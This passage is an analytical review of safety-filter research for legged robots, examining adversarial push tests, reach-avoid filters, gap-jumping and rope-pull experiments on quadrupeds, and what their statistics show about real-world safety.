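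A tester who used only random forces would have reported a safe rate of 84% or 89% for the same filter, more than 80 points higher.

Nguyen and colleagues read the table more favourably. They point out that every adversary defeats the walking policy, and say that only the gameplay filter's own adversary can exploit it. "Exploit" must mean something close to total defeat, because the robot using this filter also fell in 55% to 65% of runs against the other three adversaries. They also say the gameplay filter has a higher safe rate than the alternatives. Its rate is higher than the switching filter's in four of the six columns, but higher than that of the fallback policy used alone in only three. Averaged over the four learned adversaries, both filters have a safe rate of 31%, and the fallback policy has 34%.

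Their other conclusion, that an adversary tailored to the controller makes a better safety benchmark than random disturbances, has much better support. Every controller except the walking policy scored at least 39 points lower against each learned adversary than against either kind of random force. The walking policy's score could barely fall because it was already near zero under random forces.

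A bespoke test can mislead when each controller faces only its own adversary. Among the bold figures in the table, the switching filter ranks first with 44%, followed by the fallback policy with 37% and the gameplay filter with 3%. But the switching filter scored only 10% against the adversary built for the gameplay filter, so its 44% mostly reflects a weak attack.

The lowest figure in each row is a better guide. It is 17% for the fallback policy, 10% for the switching filter, 3% for the gameplay filter and 0% for the walking policy. Even this ranking is not fair, because the strong adversary was trained against the gameplay filter and then reused against the fallback policy and the switching filter. An equally strong adversary trained against either of those two might lower its score to 3% as well.

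### Why did one adversary do so much more harm?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter's robustness made its adversary stronger. An adversary trained against a weak defence can succeed with crude pushes, so training doesn't push it to improve. A good defence forces it to find better attacks, which then work on other controllers too.

This is plausible, but the rest of the table does not fit it well. The walking policy falls under almost any attack, so its adversary had the easiest practice opponent and should have been the weakest of the four. Instead, it was the second strongest. The other three controllers survived 36% of runs on average against it, compared with 39% against the adversary built for the fallback policy and 44% against the one built for the switching filter.

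Luck in training is another possible explanation. The table contains one adversary per controller, and two training runs with identical settings can produce different attacks. If the researchers had trained five adversaries against the switching filter, one might have found the attack that the published adversary missed.

In some training runs, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the adversary always pushed from the same side, so the controller learned to resist that side and stayed vulnerable to the other. They corrected this by taking recorded sequences of forces, reversing the sideways component, and simulating the robot's response again, so that both learners gained experience of pushes from the left and the right. To check the result, they tilted the simulated torso by different amounts and recorded which way the adversary pushed. The corrected adversary switched direction much closer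 to the point where the torso was level, as a good attacker should. The uncorrected one kept pushing the same way even when the robot was already leaning slightly in the other direction, so its push would tend to bring the robot back upright.

An engineer can spot a fault like this because a robot's left and right sides mirror each other, but has no similar check for an adversary that never learned to lift the front of the torso in mid-stride.

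The same difficulty affects another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who tested whether it helps to train the controller and the adversary separately before they compete. They saved copies of the controller during training, with and without these preliminary stages, and tested them all against one fully trained adversary. Contrary to their expectations, the preliminary stages made no noticeable difference. But they had trained that adversary specifically against the controller that went through the preliminary stages, so its attacks were better aimed at that version, which could have hidden a small benefit.

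### The filter against the adversary it simulates

The 42% in the gameplay filter's row is harder to explain than the 3%. Nguyen and colleagues trained the adversary in that column against the frozen fallback policy, and they describe training the adversary inside the gameplay filter the same way. If the two are the same network, the filter should hardly ever have lost.

In this test, the "real" robot is also simulated, and the same adversary pushes it with the same forces. So if the robot wins a simulated match and takes the proposed step, it ends up exactly where the filter predicted. The fallback policy can bring it to safety from there, because the filter has just simulated that too. The same argument applies at every later step. The robot starts in the target set, so as long as the simple stance controller can hold it there, it should never fall.

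The robot fell in 58% of runs, so at least one part of this argument does not apply. The adversary in the test may have come from a separate training run and learned different attacks. Or the stance controller may not always be able to keep the robot up in the target set. The filter would then count a match as won once the robot reached a low stance, even though it could still fall afterwards. The scores do not show which explanation is right.

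Testing the stance controller on its own would help. Without that controller, the learned fallback network fell in 12% to 15% of runs under random forces, even though it started in a low stance and only had to stay upright. The rigid-statue calculation suggests that a crouching robot should resist a steady 50 N sideways push fairly easily, so a controller that simply held the legs still might have done better. If the test shows that it does, the network should hand over to it as early as possible; otherwise, the assumption behind the target set is wrong.

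### How far ahead does the filter need to look?

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the length of the gameplay filter's simulated matches from 10 steps (a tenth of a second) to 300 steps, for both the normal reach-avoid filter and an avoid-only version.

The reach-avoid filter had a safe rate of 100% at every match length, and shorter matches only made it intervene more often. The avoid-only filter became less safe as matches got shorter, until at 10 steps it did worse than no filter.

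Most of this follows from the rules of the match. Suppose the robot needs 80 steps to settle after a walking command. A reach-avoid filter that simulates 50 steps blocks the command because the match ends before the robot settles, while one that simulates 100 steps allows it. Lengthening the match can only turn losses into wins, so this filter intervenes less often. If the command instead leads to a fall at step 80, an avoid-only filter that simulates 50 steps allows it and one that simulates 100 steps blocks it. For this filter, lengthening the match can only turn wins into losses. A longer match therefore brings both filters closer to the right answer, by making the reach-avoid filter less cautious and the avoid-only filter more cautious.

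The rules do not explain why the short-sighted avoid-only filter did worse than no filter, but the extra falls suggest that its interventions did harm. If it had only missed dangers, the robot would have fallen about as often as it did without a filter. With a tenth of a second of warning, the fallback policy would take over when the robot was already falling, or would interrupt a stride that the walking policy might have completed.

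When Nguyen and colleagues raised the limit on match length from 10 to 300 steps, the average time for a check hardly changed. A reach-avoid match ends as soon as the robot settles or falls, so few matches use the full three seconds. An engineer who does not know how far ahead the filter needs to simulate can therefore set a high limit.

The 100% safe rates need careful interpretation because the paper does not name the disturbance used in this experiment. It is very unlikely to have been one of the six in the stress test, at least under the same conditions, since the gameplay filter scored no more than 89% against any of those, with matches of the full 300 steps. The avoid-only filter also did worse here than the unfiltered walking policy, so the walking policy must have survived a fair number of runs. In the stress test, that policy survived none of its runs against the learned adversaries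 and 3% under random forces, which left a filter little or no room to do worse.

The experiment therefore probably used weaker forces than the stress test, shorter runs, or no disturbance at all. It is still a good comparison of the two match rules, because both filters presumably faced the same conditions. But it does not show that the gameplay filter keeps a robot safe in every run at 50 N, and the stress test contradicts that claim.

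### Fifty runs without a fall

In their 2026 barrier-function paper, Oh and colleagues tested a filter that adjusts the walking policy's commands instead of replacing them. The simulated Go2 had to walk in one direction while an adversary applied forces of up to 50 N. It stayed up in all 50 runs with this filter, in 19 of 50 with a switching filter, and in 8 of 50 with no filter.

A perfect score in 50 runs does not establish a perfect filter. If the true safe rate is p, the probability of 50 safe runs in a row is p⁵⁰, assuming that the runs are independent. The usual exact method for a 95% confidence interval finds the value of p at which such a streak would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

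p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929

The interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the filter could still let the robot fall in up to about 7% of runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% by the same method would take 368 runs without a fall. After 1,000 such runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.4%.

The same method gives a range of about 25% to 53% for the switching filter and 7% to 29% for the unfiltered policy. The gap between the adjusting filter and the others is too large to be due to chance.

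These intervals show how much the results vary between runs against the same adversary, but not how much they would vary with a different one. The adversary used here favours the filter, because Oh and colleagues pushed the robot with the same network that the filter uses to predict forces.

The filter therefore had an almost perfect forecast, because it had already calculated the force that would follow any command it approved. It could still fail if the critic's estimate of the robot's resulting state was wrong.

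The comparison is fair in that all three controllers faced this adversary. But only the adjusting filter's design relies on the extra round of training that produced the adversary. Oh and colleagues had trained the switching filter's fallback policy together with an earlier version, so the policy may have been less prepared for the final one. They blame the switching filter's poor score on late interventions and estimation errors. These probably contributed, but unfamiliar forces may have made the errors worse.

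In their pendulum experiment, they used a stricter test, calculating a new worst-case disturbance against each filtered controller. A tester could approximate this for the quadruped by using the 2024 procedure to train a new adversary against the walking policy and the filter together. This training should take less computing than it did for the gameplay filter, because the adjusting filter does not simulate a match at every step.

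In the 2024 results, the gameplay filter's safe rate was 42% against an adversary like the one it simulates and 3% against one trained to beat it. The newer filter might hold up better against an adversary trained to beat it, because its internal adversary practised against many kinds of controller and can react to the robot's command. But the newer filter's decisions depend entirely on the critic, and a new adversary could learn to push the robot into states that the critic wrongly rates as safe. The filter's safe rate against such an adversary can't be predicted from the existing 50 runs.

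### Jumping a gap

The gap-jumping experiment is larger and gives more detail about failures. Oh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each of three filters. The Go2 had to cross a 25 cm gap, land and remain safe while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 30 N, about 20% of its weight. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Avoid-only filter | Reach-avoid filter | Strict reach-avoid-stay filter |
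|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed safe | 85.6% (83.3–87.6) | 63.4% (60.4–66.3) | 86.9% (84.7–88.9) |
| Crossed the gap | 0.8% (0.4–1.6) | 87.4% (85.2–89.3) | 89.7% (87.7–91.4) |
| Crossed and stayed safe | 0.7% (0.3–1.4) | 63.3% (60.3–66.2) | 86.9% (84.7–88.9) |

The strict filter did better than the reach-avoid filter almost entirely because fewer robots failed after getting across. With the reach-avoid filter, 126 of the 1,000 robots never got across, and 241 got across but then failed. With the strict filter, those numbers were 103 and 28. Among the robots that got across, 72% stayed safe with the reach-avoid filter and 97% with the strict one.

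This fits the difference between their goals, since only the strict filter's goal covers what happens after the robot reaches the target. The same paper found a similar gap in a racing experiment with no adversary, where the reach-avoid filter completed 56.8% of races without a collision and the strict filter completed 98.0%. The weakness therefore comes from the reach-avoid goal and would remain if nobody pushed the robot.

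The avoid-only filter's safe rate is statistically indistinguishable from the strict filter's. Oh and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based only on matched episodes in which one filter succeeded and the other failed, and found a significant difference in safety only between the strict and reach-avoid filters. The avoid-only robot hardly ever crossed the gap, but it still failed in 144 episodes. Refusing to jump does not make it safe because the walking policy keeps driving it towards the gap.

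With the strict filter, none of the 103 robots that did not cross the gap stayed safe. Once a robot starts its jump, it cannot safely abort it. In the air, it cannot push against the ground to resist a force, so the filter has to allow for such forces before take-off. A backward push of 30 N on a 15 kg robot during a 0.3-second flight would shorten the jump by about 9 cm, more than a third of the width of the gap.

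As in the walking test, the adversary came from the same training procedure that supplies the filter's predicted forces. The 13% failure rate is precise because the test ran many episodes, but it probably underestimates the rate that an adversary built specifically to beat this filter could cause.

The two 2026 results, 100% for the walking filter and 86.9% for the jumping filter, do not show that the walking filter is better, because jumping is a harder task even with weaker pushes, and the two experiments define failure differently.

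### Random pushes in other laboratories

Other groups test quadrupeds with random or scheduled disturbances, and their scores are often much higher than those from the Princeton stress test. This is weak evidence that their controllers are better. In the 2024 table, the gameplay filter scored from 3% to 89% on the same robot, in the same simulator and with the same force limit, depending on how the forces were chosen. When two laboratories also use different robot settings, force limits and failure rules, they cannot attribute a gap of 20 or 30 points to their controllers.

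Ju and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a filter that predicts whether the robot will soon fail. They tested it with random noise in the motor commands and outside pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Across the disturbance levels they tried, their method succeeded substantially more often than PPO trained under randomised conditions, and it also did better than PPO with a simpler learned filter. The robot still did its walking task about as well.

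That is good evidence that their filter helps under the conditions they chose. However, it measures something different from the bespoke test, because their critic estimates how likely the robot is to stay up under typical disturbances. If 99 out of 100 random pushes from a given stance are harmless and one causes a fall, this critic should rate the stance as very safe, while a perfect worst-case critic would rate it as unsafe.

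The Princeton adversary also cannot directly add noise to the motor commands. Such noise can change where each foot lands, whereas a force on the torso can do so only by moving the body. A robot that passes the 50 N test might be vulnerable to motor noise, and the reverse is equally possible.

Zhang and colleagues work with much larger forces. In their review of earlier controllers, they note that the success rate of FACET, one of the two rival controllers they rebuilt for comparison, drops when pushes exceed 500 N. A robot that can survive forces near 500 N still may not survive 50 N, depending on how it withstands the larger forces.

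Their recovery policy uses a formula from the physics of balance to work out how far the robot should move the centre of its supporting feet:

distance = speed × √(height / g) + force × height / weight

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a Go2 standing still with its torso 25 cm above the ground, a 50 N push requires a shift of about 8.5 cm, which the robot can manage with a short step. A 600 N push requires a shift of about a metre, which is longer than the robot. The robot cannot stay in place under such a force and has to run in the direction of the push, so Zhang and colleagues train the policy to reach points up to 3 metres away along each axis as fast as possible.

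The policy also turns the robot to face along the line of the push, because a quadruped is more stable from front to back than from side to side. This works well if the push doesn't change direction while the robot turns. The Princeton adversary can change direction every hundredth of a second, so it could push from the side once the robot had begun to turn or run. Whether that would topple the robot at only 50 N is unknown.

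## What happened when physical robots were pulled?

A safety filter clearly helped a physical robot stay up when a person pulled it with a rope. But these tests were far smaller than the simulated ones, and a person with a rope cannot reproduce the learned adversary's forces. The results show that the method works outside the simulator, but they don't show that a robot can withstand every pull of up to 50 N.

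### The rope tests on the Spirit S40

Nguyen and colleagues had the S40 walk across a flat floor to a goal while a person pulled on a rope fixed to its torso. A force meter at the other end of the rope measured the pull 1,000 times a second, to the nearest 0.1 N, and a motion-tracking system recorded its direction. The meter gave a visible and audible warning at 40 N and again at 50 N. The robot made ten runs with each controller.

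The researchers counted falls and also sorted the attacks by strength. They treated an attack as roughly within the limit if its force was at most 10% over it, or up to 55 N. The last column of the table shows the totals of 56, 28 and 16 minus those attacks.

| Controller | Safe runs | Attacks up to 55 N withstood | Attacks above 55 N withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy with gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 33 of 35 | 20 of 21 |
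| Walking policy with switching filter | 4 of 10 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 13 |
| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 11 |

Oddly, all three controllers withstood a larger share of the stronger attacks than of the weaker ones. One likely reason is that a fall can end a pull while the force is still rising. The meter then records a lower peak than the pull would have reached, and the attack may be counted as a weaker one. The figures for attacks up to 55 N may therefore slightly understate the controllers' performance.

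The strength of the pulls also differed between controllers. About 38% of the pulls on the robot with the gameplay filter were above 55 N, compared with 46% for the switching filter and 69% for the unfiltered robot. Comparing only the weaker pulls partly corrects for this difference, and the gameplay filter still performed best.

Ten runs are enough to show that the gameplay filter is better than no filter. If the filter made no difference, all seven safe runs would go to the same controller by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two filters is much weaker. If their 11 safe runs were divided by chance, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. The filters differ more clearly in the count of weaker attacks, but attacks in the same run are not independent, because they involve the same robot, floor and person within about half a minute.

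### Were the falls within the limit?

Two pulls of no more than 55 N made the robot fall while it was using the gameplay filter. These falls count as failures of the filter only if the pulls were within its stated limit of 50 N. Across the three runs that ended in a fall, the lowest peak force was 52.7 N and the average peak was 59.8 N. If the strongest pull in each run caused the fall, one pull was 52.7 N, another was between 52.7 and 55 N, and the third was about 72 to 74 N. All three would then exceed the limit, two of them by no more than 5 N.

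This is not certain, because a robot can survive a strong pull and then fall to a weaker one later in the same run. But the other two controllers definitely failed within the limit. The robot with the switching filter fell in a run where the force never exceeded 40.0 N, and the unfiltered robot fell in one with a peak force of 41.4 N.

The robot also survived pulls well above the limit. In the seven safe runs with the gameplay filter, the peak force averaged 67.5 N and reached 70.5 N. The robot fell at about 53 N in another run, so there is no single force at which it falls. The direction of the pull and the position of the feet presumably explain much of the difference.

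### Why ten runs cannot rank two good controllers

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the rope test on the Go2, comparing their gameplay filter with the controller supplied by the robot's manufacturer, Unitree. The robot stayed up in 8 of 10 runs with the filter and 7 of 10 with Unitree's controller. Each controller withstood all five pulls within the limit, so every fall came from a stronger pull.

This result is as close to a tie as it could be. The two controllers had 15 safe runs between them, and an odd number cannot split evenly, so a difference of one is the smallest possible. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the same exact method as for the simulated runs, overlap almost completely:

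- gameplay filter, 8 of 10: 44% to 97%
- manufacturer's controller, 7 of 10: 35% to 93%

Suppose the true safe rates really were 80% and 70%. A standard formula gives the number of runs per controller needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

That would be 580 runs. At half a minute per run, the pulling alone would take nearly five hours, and the robot would fall about 145 times.

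The five attacks within the limit give even less information, since a controller that survives all five could have a true survival rate as low as 48%. The Go2 experiment shows that the researchers could move their method to a second robot and get a result in the same range as a commercial controller's, but not that the filter is safer than the controller already on the robot.

### How hard a pull can each controller take?

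In a separate experiment on the S40, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the largest force the robot withstood under each controller. They pulled from the left and the right, at low angles (about −6° to 23°) and high angles (about 29° to 57°). The table gives the forces in newtons from the May 2024 version of their paper. A plus sign means the robot was still standing at the strongest pull the person managed, so the true limit is higher.

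| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low stance | 151.9+ | 173.7+ | 140.3+ | 142.6+ |
| Learned fallback network | 100.5+ | 150.3+ | 121.6+ | 121.9+ |
| Learned network combined with fixed stance | 87.1+ | 61.1+ | 99.3+ | 59.1+ |
| Handwritten walking policy | 83.2 | 96.9 | 82.8+ | 59.0 |
| Network trained with random disturbances | 46.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 72.1+ |

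The fixed stance, which only holds the legs in position, has the highest figure in every column. That does not prove it is stronger than the learned network, because neither controller reached its limit. The researchers explain that the robot could move towards the person pulling it, which stopped the person from adding more force in ten attempts. A robot holding a fixed pose cannot step, so it presumably slid. The combined fallback has lower figures than either of its parts, but these too are only the strongest pulls the person managed to apply.

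According to the paper's text, the learned network can withstand 150 N from all directions, but the table supports this for only one of the four. In the others, the robot withstood between 100 and 122 N, and nobody established whether it could withstand more.

Even with these gaps, the experiment helps show whether the simple stance controller can keep a robot up once it is in the target set, which the simulated stress test left open. On the physical S40, the controller withstood at least 140 N from each direction tried, nearly three times the design limit. This supports the assumption behind the target set, at least for pulls that a person can produce. The learned network showed no advantage over the fixed stance once the robot was in a low stance, which suggests that the network's main contribution is to get a walking robot into that stance.

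Training with random disturbances was a poor substitute for training against an adversary. The robot whose network was trained this way fell at 43 N when pulled from the left at a high angle, although it withstood 72 N from the right. An attacker who knew about the weak side could therefore topple the robot with only 60% of the force it withstood from the other side.

The controllers trained with rewards, and one that ISAACS trained with the avoid-only goal, overreacted and flipped the robot over almost immediately, before anyone pulled it. The reach-avoid controllers brought it to a stable stance. The training goal can therefore affect whether a controller works on a physical robot at all, as well as how well it resists a pull.

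A worst-case safety claim depends on the smallest force that can topple the robot, not the largest it has withstood. In this experiment, the handwritten walking policy withstood 96.9 N in one direction, yet it fell in a rope-test run where the force never exceeded 41.4 N. A designer who promises safety up to 50 N needs to find that smallest force by searching over directions, timing and postures.

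### Irregular ground

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the S40, without pulling on it, on ground that was not included in its filter's training. The 2-by-4-metre course had a 15-degree slope along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 and 15 cm high.

The robot stayed safe in all ten runs with the gameplay filter, but in only five of ten with the switching filter and five of ten with no filter. If the gameplay filter were no better than one of these alternatives, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the rope test gave that the gameplay filter is better than the switching filter.

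The robot fell as often with the switching filter as it did with no filter, but the filter was not too passive. In its successful runs, it took over in 22% of time steps, compared with 19% for the gameplay filter. Its interventions may have come too late or at the wrong moments. In one of its five safe runs, the robot never reached the goal.

A filter trained only against pushes on flat ground also worked on slopes and soft mounds, which is the best physical evidence for using a force to represent modeling errors. But a force on the torso may not represent every kind of ground equally well. These runs did not include ice, for instance, which reduces the grip the legs need to resist a push.

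### Two later demonstrations

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared a controller trained by MAGICS with one trained by ISAACS. They trained both for 1.5 million steps with simulated forces of up to 50 N, put each into a switching filter on a Go2, and had a person pull the robot from different angles. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds while the pulling force peaked above 120 N, about 82% of the robot's weight. The ISAACS robot fell in a test where the force peaked below 120 N.

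The paper describes one test per controller and does not state the number of runs. If each controller had a 50% chance of surviving, the new one would survive and the old one would fall in a quarter of such comparisons. The person pulling the robots also chose the pulls during the test, so the two robots did not face the same sequence. The MAGICS trace shows that the robot can survive a pull well over twice as strong as any in its training, but one trace per controller is too little evidence to rank the training methods.

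The 2026 gap jump by Oh and colleagues is also a demonstration. A sequence of pictures shows a physical Go2 with the strict reach-avoid-stay filter crossing the gap and staying up after it lands. The paper does not report the number of hardware attempts or any pulling force. The robot succeeded in 86.9% of simulated episodes, but one successful jump cannot confirm that rate, because a robot that succeeded half the time could produce the same pictures within a few attempts. The pictures of the other two filters failing come only from simulation.

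The jump shows that a controller trained entirely in simulation can perform a difficult movement on the real machine. The robot must take off with enough speed and absorb the landing, so large errors in the simulated motors or feet would probably have spoiled the jump.

### Why a person with a rope is not the worst case

A person pulling the robot with a rope sees its outward movement but not its joint readings, and takes about a fifth of a second to react. The simulated adversary could change its force 20 times in that period. A rope can only pull, its attachment point is fixed during a run, and the person normally stands too high to pull the torso downwards. Within its limits, the simulated adversary can also push, change where its force is applied, and pull the torso downwards.

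In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot used at ETH Zurich. The robot walked across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The volunteers used joysticks to push its torso with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis and to interfere with its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each person had five minutes to make the robot fall.

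Only three of the 100 volunteers made the robot fall, and they needed 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary needed 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers had withheld the joint readings from it and limited it to five changes a second to make the contest fairer. A person pulling a rope has less control than these volunteers had, because the joystick produced exactly the force they chose.

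Conventional push tests also failed to reveal the weakness. Shi and colleagues tried four of them on the same controller, including a constant push, a new random push every two seconds, and a 0.2-second impact. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same range of forces always did. A controller can therefore stay upright throughout a rope test and still have a serious weakness.

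A fall within the limit is easier to interpret than a survival, because it is evidence against the controller even if the person pulling was unskilled. The switching filter's fall at no more than 40.0 N is therefore stronger evidence than its several survivals at higher forces.

A person cannot repeat a pull exactly. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the conditions of their physical tests cannot be reproduced. The strength and direction of the pull vary with the person's arm movement, and the rope may be slack at the start. The robot may also be at a different point in its stride. If a stride takes half a second, a pull that begins a tenth of a second later comes a fifth of a stride later, when a different foot may be in the air. A motorised winch could repeat the same sequence of forces, but it would still have to start at the same point in the stride.

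### Do failures found in simulation recur on the robot?

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem of repeating a push by attacking the robot through its software. They used a more capable ANYmal controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and rarely failed in the field. Their adversary could add a small error to the robot's estimate of its orientation and change the commands that tell it how fast to walk and turn. A computer can feed both into a physical robot precisely.

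The researchers kept the attacks close to what a robot might meet in use. The orientation error could be at most 3° about each axis, and motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on flat indoor ground. Each input could change by no more than a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. During training, they also penalised abrupt changes, because an unrestricted adversary tended to alternate between extreme values.

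In simulation, the attack toppled the robot when the orientation error could reach 3°, but not when the researchers scaled the error down to 2°. The physical robot also stayed upright at 2° and lost its balance at 3°, where an early stop ended the run before it could fall and damage itself. The match at 2° also matters, because a simulator that made the robot too easy to topple would have predicted a fall there.

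Shi and colleagues retrained the controller, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attacks in 5% of cases. New adversaries could not topple the retrained controller in simulation, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Their attacks also failed on the physical robot while an operator also pushed it. The robot followed its walking commands about as accurately as before. In this case, simulation correctly predicted a weakness in the physical robot, and retraining in simulation corrected it.

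Each setting has only a yes-or-no result, so the results do not show how often simulated failures recur. They also concern a different kind of attack. A false tilt reading enters the real controller exactly as it enters the simulated one, but the effect of a push depends on how the feet grip, slip and bend, which is harder to simulate accurately. Shi and colleagues left forces out of their physical attacks because they could not replicate them accurately on a real robot.

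Another of their simulated experiments suggests that testing with force alone could miss important failures. They tested the same controller with false orientation readings, altered commands, and forces of up to 15 N on the feet. Within the chosen limits, none of these toppled the robot on its own, but every combination of two did. A robot could therefore pass the 50 N test and still fall when a weaker pull coincides with a poor estimate of its tilt. The two may well occur together on a physical robot, because being pushed tends to make the estimate worse.

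## What does a good score show about safety in the world?

Suppose a company wants a 15 kg quadruped to inspect its warehouse. The supplier reports that the robot stayed up in 99% of simulated runs against an adversary limited to 50 N. To conclude that the robot is safe to use, the company has to assume five things:

- the adversary found the most harmful forces within the limit
- the limit covers the pushes the robot will meet in the warehouse
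- a force on the torso is an adequate substitute for errors in friction, motors, ground contact and sensing
- the simulator is accurate in the moments when the robot nearly falls
- a fall is the harm that matters

If the company is 90% sure of each of the five assumptions, and its doubts are independent, it should be only 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). The robot may still be safe if one of them is false, but the company can no longer conclude that from the 99% figure.

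### Did the adversary find the worst force?

The gameplay filter's results show how this assumption can fail. The filter scored 3% against one learned adversary and at least 35% against three others, all with the same force limit. A supplier that had trained only one of those three adversaries would have reported a much higher score.

A tester can reduce the risk of missing a serious weakness by training several new adversaries against the finished controller and reporting the lowest score. If each run has a 30% chance of finding the weakness, one run misses it 70% of the time, five runs 17%, and ten runs 3%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share a learning algorithm, a network design and a set of starting states may all miss the same weakness, so varying these would also help. The tester should also train new adversaries after every change to the controller,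 since the old ones may target a weakness that no longer exists.

### Does 50 N cover the pushes the robot will meet?

A person can easily exceed the 50 N design limit. In the rope tests on the Go2, Nguyen and colleagues recorded one pull of 215 N, more than four times that limit. The robot withstood it, but the design limit gave no assurance that it would.

The form of the limit matters as well as its size. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) points out that a limit on the disturbance at each moment lets the adversary push at full strength indefinitely, whereas some real disturbances are strong but brief. For example, a 200 N kick lasting a twentieth of a second delivers an impulse (force multiplied by time) of 10 newton-seconds (N·s), enough to give a free 15 kg body a speed of 0.67 metres per second. A 50 N push delivers the same impulse in a fifth of a second, and 150 N·s over three seconds.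 The test therefore excludes the kick but allows a push with 15 times its impulse. Raising the limit to 200 N would include the kick, but it would also let the adversary lift the robot, which weighs only 147 N, off the floor.

Instead, So and colleagues limit the disturbance's total effort. Their safety value for a state is the smallest total effort a disturbance needs to cause a failure from that state while a given fallback policy is in control. If the disturbance is a force and this value is 12 N·s, no push with a smaller total can cause a failure, however the adversary spreads it over time.

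The experiments used a simulated robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, which had to get through a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 metres per second. Filters trained with the ISAACS method gave too little protection when their disturbance limit was small and held the robot back when it was large. The new filter balanced safety and progress better than the ISAACS filters did at any limit tested. However, the experiments tested collision avoidance rather than staying upright, and the proofs apply to the exact safety value, not to the learned approximation.

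A limit on total effort also has a drawback, because a steady 5 N breeze would use up a 12 N·s budget in 2.4 seconds even if it posed no danger. A test for an outdoor quadruped would probably need both kinds of limit.

### Can a force on the torso stand in for other errors?

Nguyen and colleagues define disturbances broadly to include floor friction, manufacturing tolerances, motor performance and errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. In the quadruped experiments, however, the adversary controlled only a force on the torso. This force can stand in for the other disturbances only if, whenever one of them could topple the robot, some permitted force could too. That is plausible for an unexpected load on the robot's back, which acts much like a downward push, but less so for a patch of oil under one foot, because no force on the torso can make that foot lose its grip while the other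 three hold.

Slippery ground can also turn a good response into a bad one. In the earlier rigid-statue example, the feet gripped until the sideways force reached 60% of the robot's weight, or 88 N. If oil reduces this to 10%, they start to slide at 15 N. A policy trained on a floor with good grip can resist a sideways push by bracing the robot's legs against the ground. On oil, bracing could make the feet slide out from under the robot, and training with stronger pushes might only teach the policy to brace harder.

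A delayed sensor causes a different kind of error. If a torso is rolling at 60° per second and the tilt reading arrives a twentieth of a second late, the controller responds to a posture that is 3° out of date. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, false tilt readings of up to 3°, combined with altered walking commands, toppled an ANYmal. Nguyen and colleagues assume the robot's estimate of its state is reasonably accurate. They suggest allowing for moderate errors by enlarging the failure set and the range of disturbances, but leave larger faults, such as a failed sensor, to other kinds of filter. In *SafeMind*, Zhang and colleagues list delayed perception and mistaken readings of foot contact among the known weaknesses of learned walking controllers.

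A simulation by So and colleagues provides some evidence on whether training against a bounded disturbance also protects against delay. Six vehicles had to swap places without colliding while their actual acceleration lagged behind their commands. None of the filters had been trained with this lag. The ISAACS filter did fairly well with a moderate lag but much worse with a longer one. The vehicles were far simpler than a quadruped, but the result shows that robustness to one kind of error may extend only partly to another.

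Letting the adversary choose the floor's friction, the sensor errors and the delay as well as the force would broaden the test, but each extra choice adds combinations to search and makes the adversary more likely to miss the worst one. Varying the conditions at random is easier and should catch common failures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, evaluated *SafeMind* on 12 types of terrain and with changes to the robot's body. Random variation will still tend to miss a failure that occurs only when a wet floor, a delayed sensor reading and a badly timed push coincide.

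### Is the simulator accurate when the robot nearly falls?

A simulator can predict ordinary walking well and still be wrong about the moment when a foot slips. Small errors matter when the robot is close to falling. The statue in the earlier example tips under a sideways push of 57 N when its feet are 15.5 cm from its centre line. If its feet are actually 3 cm closer in than the simulator predicts, it tips at 46 N, so a 50 N push that it withstands in simulation would topple it in reality.

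The simulated stress test could not reveal physics errors in the gameplay filter, because the filter uses PyBullet to predict whether the robot will fall, and PyBullet also calculated how the robot moved in the test. The filter's predictions could still be wrong about the adversary's forces. A stricter test would keep PyBullet in the filter and use another simulator, such as MuJoCo, to calculate how the robot moves.

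Using several simulators helps only where they differ. If they all load the same model file from the manufacturer, and that file overstates the strength of the motors, they will all simulate motors that are too strong.

Physical tests with a repeatable push would be a more direct check. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing hand pushes, kicks and ropes with a linear impactor, a machine that strikes the robot along a straight line. An engineer could apply the same measured impact to the real robot and its simulated copy, then compare how they move. The results would apply more to kicks than to the long, changing pulls that a learned adversary uses.

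### Is a fall the harm that matters?

A quadruped can stay upright while stepping on someone's hand, and the movement that prevents a fall can itself hurt someone. In the 2024 experiments, the filter sometimes made the S40 spring into a wide stance, and a leg that shoots out sideways could hit a bystander. The filter had no camera, so it would have reacted the same way with a child sitting next to the robot. The test's rules also count crouching as safe, even where it is dangerous, such as in the path of a forklift, and count a fall onto empty grass as a failure although it harms nobody.

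Researchers can add other harms to the definition of failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, do this for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Their balance signal depends on the height and orientation of the robot's body, and a positive value means a violation. When the robot also has to avoid moving obstacles, they use

safety signal = the largest of (balance, distance and contact signals)

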